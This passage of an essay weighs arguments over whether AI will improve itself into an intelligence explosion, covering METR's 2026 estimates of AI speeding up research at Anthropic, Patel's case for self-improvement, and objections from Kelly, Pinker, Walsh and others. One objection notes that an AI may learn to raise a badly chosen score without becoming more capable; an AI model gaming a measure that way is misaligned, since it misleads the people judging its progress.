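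Language models have made Walsh's distinction less sharp. Unlike speech recognisers, they can write computer programs, and much of AI research consists of writing programs and running experiments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives minor examples of AI already helping with AI research, such as finding better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks.

### How much AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

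AI can speed up research without inventing training methods by itself. The AI company Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output needn't have grown as much. Kwa (2026) uses the report to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, disagree.

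METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the pace of progress instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

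METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. The acceleration is therefore closer to Good's mechanism than to Kurzweil's hardware trend. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

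Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Also, not every acceleration comes from AI. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason through problems before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that a feedback loop explained the high scores of Anthropic's Mythos model. He suggested that the company might have been catching up with its rivals or might have trained an unusually large model. A commenter on Todd's blog describes a chart in which Naam converted Anthropic's scores to a common scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google.

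Even a reliable figure of 1.9 wouldn't reveal p. A company might double its pace once, when it adopts good coding agents, and then continue at the new speed. An explosion would require AI's contribution to keep growing faster than the difficulty of the work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule this out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

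### Is AI research the kind of work AI is good at?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, where a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks a computer can check much of AI research too. For example, a company can test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

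If that is right, Walsh's distinction matters much less, because improving a learning algorithm is itself a task with a score. Patel also thinks persistent machines could find many ideas that people have missed. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

Patel (2026) responds to several readers who disagreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is choosing what to measure, since an AI may learn to raise a badly chosen score without becoming more capable. She also thought Patel had skipped over the difficulty of producing the right training data. Patel replied that predicting unseen text directly measures progress in the first stage of training, and that more general tests exist, such as how quickly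 an AI masters a video game it has never played. He also described a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in that first stage than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter it and generate artificial text. Patel concludes that AI good at machine-learning research could also do this work.

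Wu's objection has some force, because METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely those track broader ability. Patel's replies are also mainly about whether AI can do the research, and leave open how quickly the research gets harder. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Naam's model allows for that, because even with p above 1, a sudden large increase in research effort would bring rapid progress until the growing difficulty slowed it again.

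## Kelly and Pinker: is intelligence one quantity, and is more of it enough?

Naam models each mind's intelligence as a number, and Walsh assumes that such a number exists. Kelly doesn't think it does. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he lists five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon. He finds no evidence for any of them and offers five counterclaims.

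| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| People will build a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI won't be either |
| People can build human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how far anyone can reproduce human thinking in other materials |
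| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that all five of Kelly's counterclaims could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because a machine needn't be humanlike or unlimited to outperform people. He is right about most of them. But if the first is true, it is unclear what "outperform people" means, and if the last is true, outperforming people would change less than enthusiasts expect.

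### What "smarter than humans" could mean

Kelly objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with a small animal at the low end, a genius near the high end and AI higher still. He compares this to the old idea of evolution as a ladder. Every living species comes from an equally long line of successful ancestors, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people. He doubts that anyone could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but people are much better at other things. Kelly expects AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" rather than simply superior to ours.

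Brock (2026) makes the same complaint in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence "is what the tests test", and a later collection of about 70 expert definitions, no two of which quite agreed.

Felten leaves open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but denies that this would make comparison meaningless. He gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the job than Felten, because they beat him at all of these skills. A reader of his post objected that people know which skills make a centre fielder, whereas nobody has a full list for intelligence. This is a fair objection to calling a machine smarter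 in general, but it matters less for Good's argument, which needs only a machine that is better at designing AI. People could judge that by testing the AI it designed, without listing the skills involved.

The more closely abilities are correlated, the more often one mind will be better than another at everything. Suppose two minds are equally likely to be better at each of ten unrelated abilities. The chance that one of them is better at all ten is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, one mind would always be better at all ten. Kelly's view is therefore most convincing if abilities are largely unrelated.

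Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in the autumn of 2026. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Most of their exchange was about whether AI might kill everyone, but Pinker's first argument was close to Kelly's. He complained that people who fear this treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals through humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others.

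Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent still and some later model to surpass humans, none of which requires a machine that knows everything.

He also argues that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. This partly answers Kelly's challenge about animals, though a common factor still allows exceptions such as the squirrel. Among AI systems, Alexander says, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

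The comparison between AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because it spans generations from GPT-2 to GPT-6. Later models had more computing power and more data, and their developers were trying to improve many skills at once. Most scores would have risen over time even if the abilities were only weakly related. A stricter test would compare models of the same age and cost.

There is also evidence that abilities don't all improve together. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that require judgement as well as coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so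 a model can be very good at one part of that research and poor at another.

Pinker kept to his view in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a pastiche of Rand, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. Robbins also asks of the supposedly smarter machine, "Smarter at what?" That is a good question, but it can be answered once someone specifies the task.

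A rough scale can also be useful if it predicts well. Alexander recalls that in 2022 language models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. He expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 added them easily. This counts against Pinker's scepticism about the scale, but it doesn't show that AI will improve itself without people, because people were in charge of building each of these models.

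Felten thinks that if machine intelligence stays many-dimensional, machines will surpass people gradually, in one dimension after another. On that view, nobody could name the day AI became smarter than humans, but it could still become better at most of the work people do.

### General minds and silicon minds

Kelly's second counterclaim is that a mind can't be the best at everything. Engineers have to make trade-offs, so a "do everything" mind will be worse at each task than a specialist, just as a Swiss army knife is worse at each job than the proper tool. He thinks human intelligence is itself highly specialised, having evolved to keep one species alive on one planet.

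Language models have made this look doubtful, because the same model can write programs, translate and work on research mathematics. Specialised software may still be better at a particular job, but an AI agent can use that software as a tool, as a person uses a calculator. Kelly came close to predicting this use of tools, because he expected people to combine many kinds of thinking into larger "societies of mind".

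His third counterclaim concerns the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that one general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can. Believers in the singularity use it to argue that silicon could run a human mind. Kelly replies that the equivalence assumes unlimited memory and time. Real machines have neither, and two very different machines won't do the same things equally fast. He concludes that only very human-like tissue can produce very human-like thought, and that making such tissue would cost more than having a child.

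Kelly's premise is right, but his conclusion goes too far, because silicon may imitate a brain inefficiently and still be fast enough to compensate. His conclusion is also little reason to doubt that superhuman AI is possible. He expects large silicon minds to be complex and unlike ours, and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. But aeroplanes are also much faster than birds, and a mind unlike ours could likewise surpass ours.

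### Speed, human level and limits

Walsh doubts that faster hardware alone will make machines more intelligent. He borrows Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but still won't play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh sees no clear reason why a higher clock speed would replace them.

In support, he quotes Pinker, who told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. Pinker said that imagining a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, and that the domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars people imagined in his childhood had never arrived. He added that processing power is not a "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

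Pinker's warning about imagination applies to forecasts that rely on a vivid picture, but Good offered an argument whose steps critics can examine. Pinker's list of disappointments is also selective, since people imagined flying machines and Moon landings long before they achieved them.

Yampolskiy replies to the dog argument by saying that nobody has run the experiment. An Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech, but a faster one can do it. He suggests that a dog might likewise learn to play decent chess if it had thousands of years of training. He answers the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by citing people who have thought almost normally with much of their brain missing.

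The history of AI is better evidence than either dog analogy. Faster computers let researchers train larger networks on more data, which is closer to giving the dog a bigger brain and a longer education. Walsh himself says that the recent gains in deep learning came largely from bigger networks and datasets. Processing power was not enough by itself, but it contributed much more than Pinker's remark suggests. Speed also becomes valuable once a machine can do the work, since a researcher who thought a hundred times faster would get through a century of thinking in a year.

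Walsh next disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that human-level AI would lead quickly to something greater. He asks which human Bostrom means, since the average person is far less intelligent than the cleverest person who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they thought, and Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is too. Some proponents of the singularity say that human level matters because only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that starts an intelligence explosion, which is the point in dispute.

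Yampolskiy suggests that some experts have a better reason than vanity, since the Church–Turing thesis treats a person with unlimited paper and time as equivalent to a universal computer. But ordinary computers, given enough memory, have been universal for decades, and none has started an intelligence explosion. His other remark supports Walsh's argument. Human programmers already have access to their own source code, their DNA, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

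Walsh is probably right that nothing in nature makes human-level intelligence a tipping point. It still matters in practice because humans currently do AI research. An AI slightly worse than an AI company's staff can assist them, while one slightly better could replace them and run in thousands of copies. If Felten is right that progress is gradual, even this replacement would happen one task at a time.

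Kelly and Walsh both think intelligence may have an upper limit. Kelly argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason probably is too, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Walsh adds that limits can emerge from complex systems as well as from physics. For example, brain size in primates correlates with the size of their social groups, which suggests that humans can maintain at most 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think either that human intelligence is near its limit or that the limit is far above it.

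An intelligence explosion doesn't require infinite intelligence, only a lot of room above the human level. Yampolskiy thinks the limits may be too far away to matter in practice. He also gives checkers as a case where the limit is close, because programs have solved the game completely and no player can improve on them. Alexander accepts that progress will flatten out eventually but says nobody has a compelling argument for where. In chess, at least, there was plenty of room above the best humans. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to believe that the best human mathematicians had reached a ceiling either.

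### Are only the inputs growing exponentially?

Kelly also disputes the rate of progress. He could find no measure of AI's intelligence that doubled at regular intervals. "The only thing expanding on an exponential curve", he wrote, was the inputs, such as computing power, that people put into AI.

Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence. Kurzweil answered that AI improves by levels. Each new level, he said, takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so exponential progress in these adds levels at a linear rate. He added that AI was not many levels away from matching the neocortex, and that he was still comfortable with his date of 2029. Kelly took this linear progress as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

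METR's measurements now provide the sort of evidence Kelly was looking for. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 for certain software tasks, and every three to four months since 2024. At the older rate, the task length grows about 3.3-fold each year; at the newer rate, it grows 8- to 16-fold.

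This is exponential growth, but it also fits Kurzweil's answer. Suppose each level takes ten times as much computing as the last and doubles the length of the tasks AI can finish. If computing grows exponentially, the levels rise in a straight line while task length grows exponentially. Kelly and Kurzweil could be describing the same progress on different scales, which is the difficulty Walsh raised about measuring intelligence. Kelly's more serious point is that progress could slow if the inputs stopped growing, unless AI found enough improvements of its own to make up the difference.

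The measurements have become very uncertain for the best models. In January 2026, when the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. These point estimates imply a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were long enough. The bottom of that range would mean almost no improvement.

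Naam (2026) doubts that these figures describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In another comparison, the estimate for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which benchmark designers tend to leave out because they need tasks that a computer can mark.

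Task lengths could be much shorter in offices than on benchmarks and still double at the same pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted, though four months is too short to establish a trend. For now, Kelly's claim is wrong about tasks that a computer can mark but might still hold for much of the work people do.

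### Thinkism

Kelly's last counterclaim would matter even if AI became vastly more intelligent than people. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Somebody has to do the experiments, and these can go only as fast as the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Pinker similarly wrote in 2026 that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment.

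Simulations don't entirely solve this problem. Kelly says a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and people have to check it against reality to learn whether the omission matters. He accepts that simulations can pick out promising experiments and that AI will make discovery significantly faster.

Waiting for experiments can limit how much an AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes ten years, and eight of them are spent on experiments that nobody can speed up. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years, so the project would go only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if a fraction s of the time is spent on such experiments, faster thinking alone can speed up the project by a factor of at most 1/s. An AI might exceed this limit by choosing better experiments so that it needed fewer, or by running more of them at once.

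Mathematics has no such delays, because a computer can check a proof as soon as somebody writes it. Progress there has been faster than forecasters expected. According to Williams, a group with strong records estimated in 2022 that AI had a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won gold in July 2025. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. So a lack of thinking was much of what had held mathematics back.

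A computer can't check a claim about a living cell in the same way. An AI may think of a hypothesis within seconds, but somebody then has to test it, and Kelly notes that experiments on living things take days at the least and sometimes years. We therefore can't infer from the results in mathematics how much AI will speed up research on cancer or ageing, Kelly's main examples.

Thinkism is a strong objection to Vinge's idea that the world could be transformed within a month or two, but a weaker one to a transformation that takes ten or twenty years. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments show at most that AI will advance more slowly and unevenly than enthusiasts expect, not that it will advance in a different direction.

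Kelly applies the same objection to self-improvement. Inventing a better mind takes experiments, data and trial and error, so an AI can't design a smarter successor by thinking alone. But AI experiments run on computers, and an AI agent can start them and read the results without waiting for cells to grow or somebody to build a collider. The main delays come from long training runs and the supply of chips. Choosing a research direction is harder to speed up. Newsroom America gives it as an example of work that is difficult to train a model to do well because success is slow to confirm.
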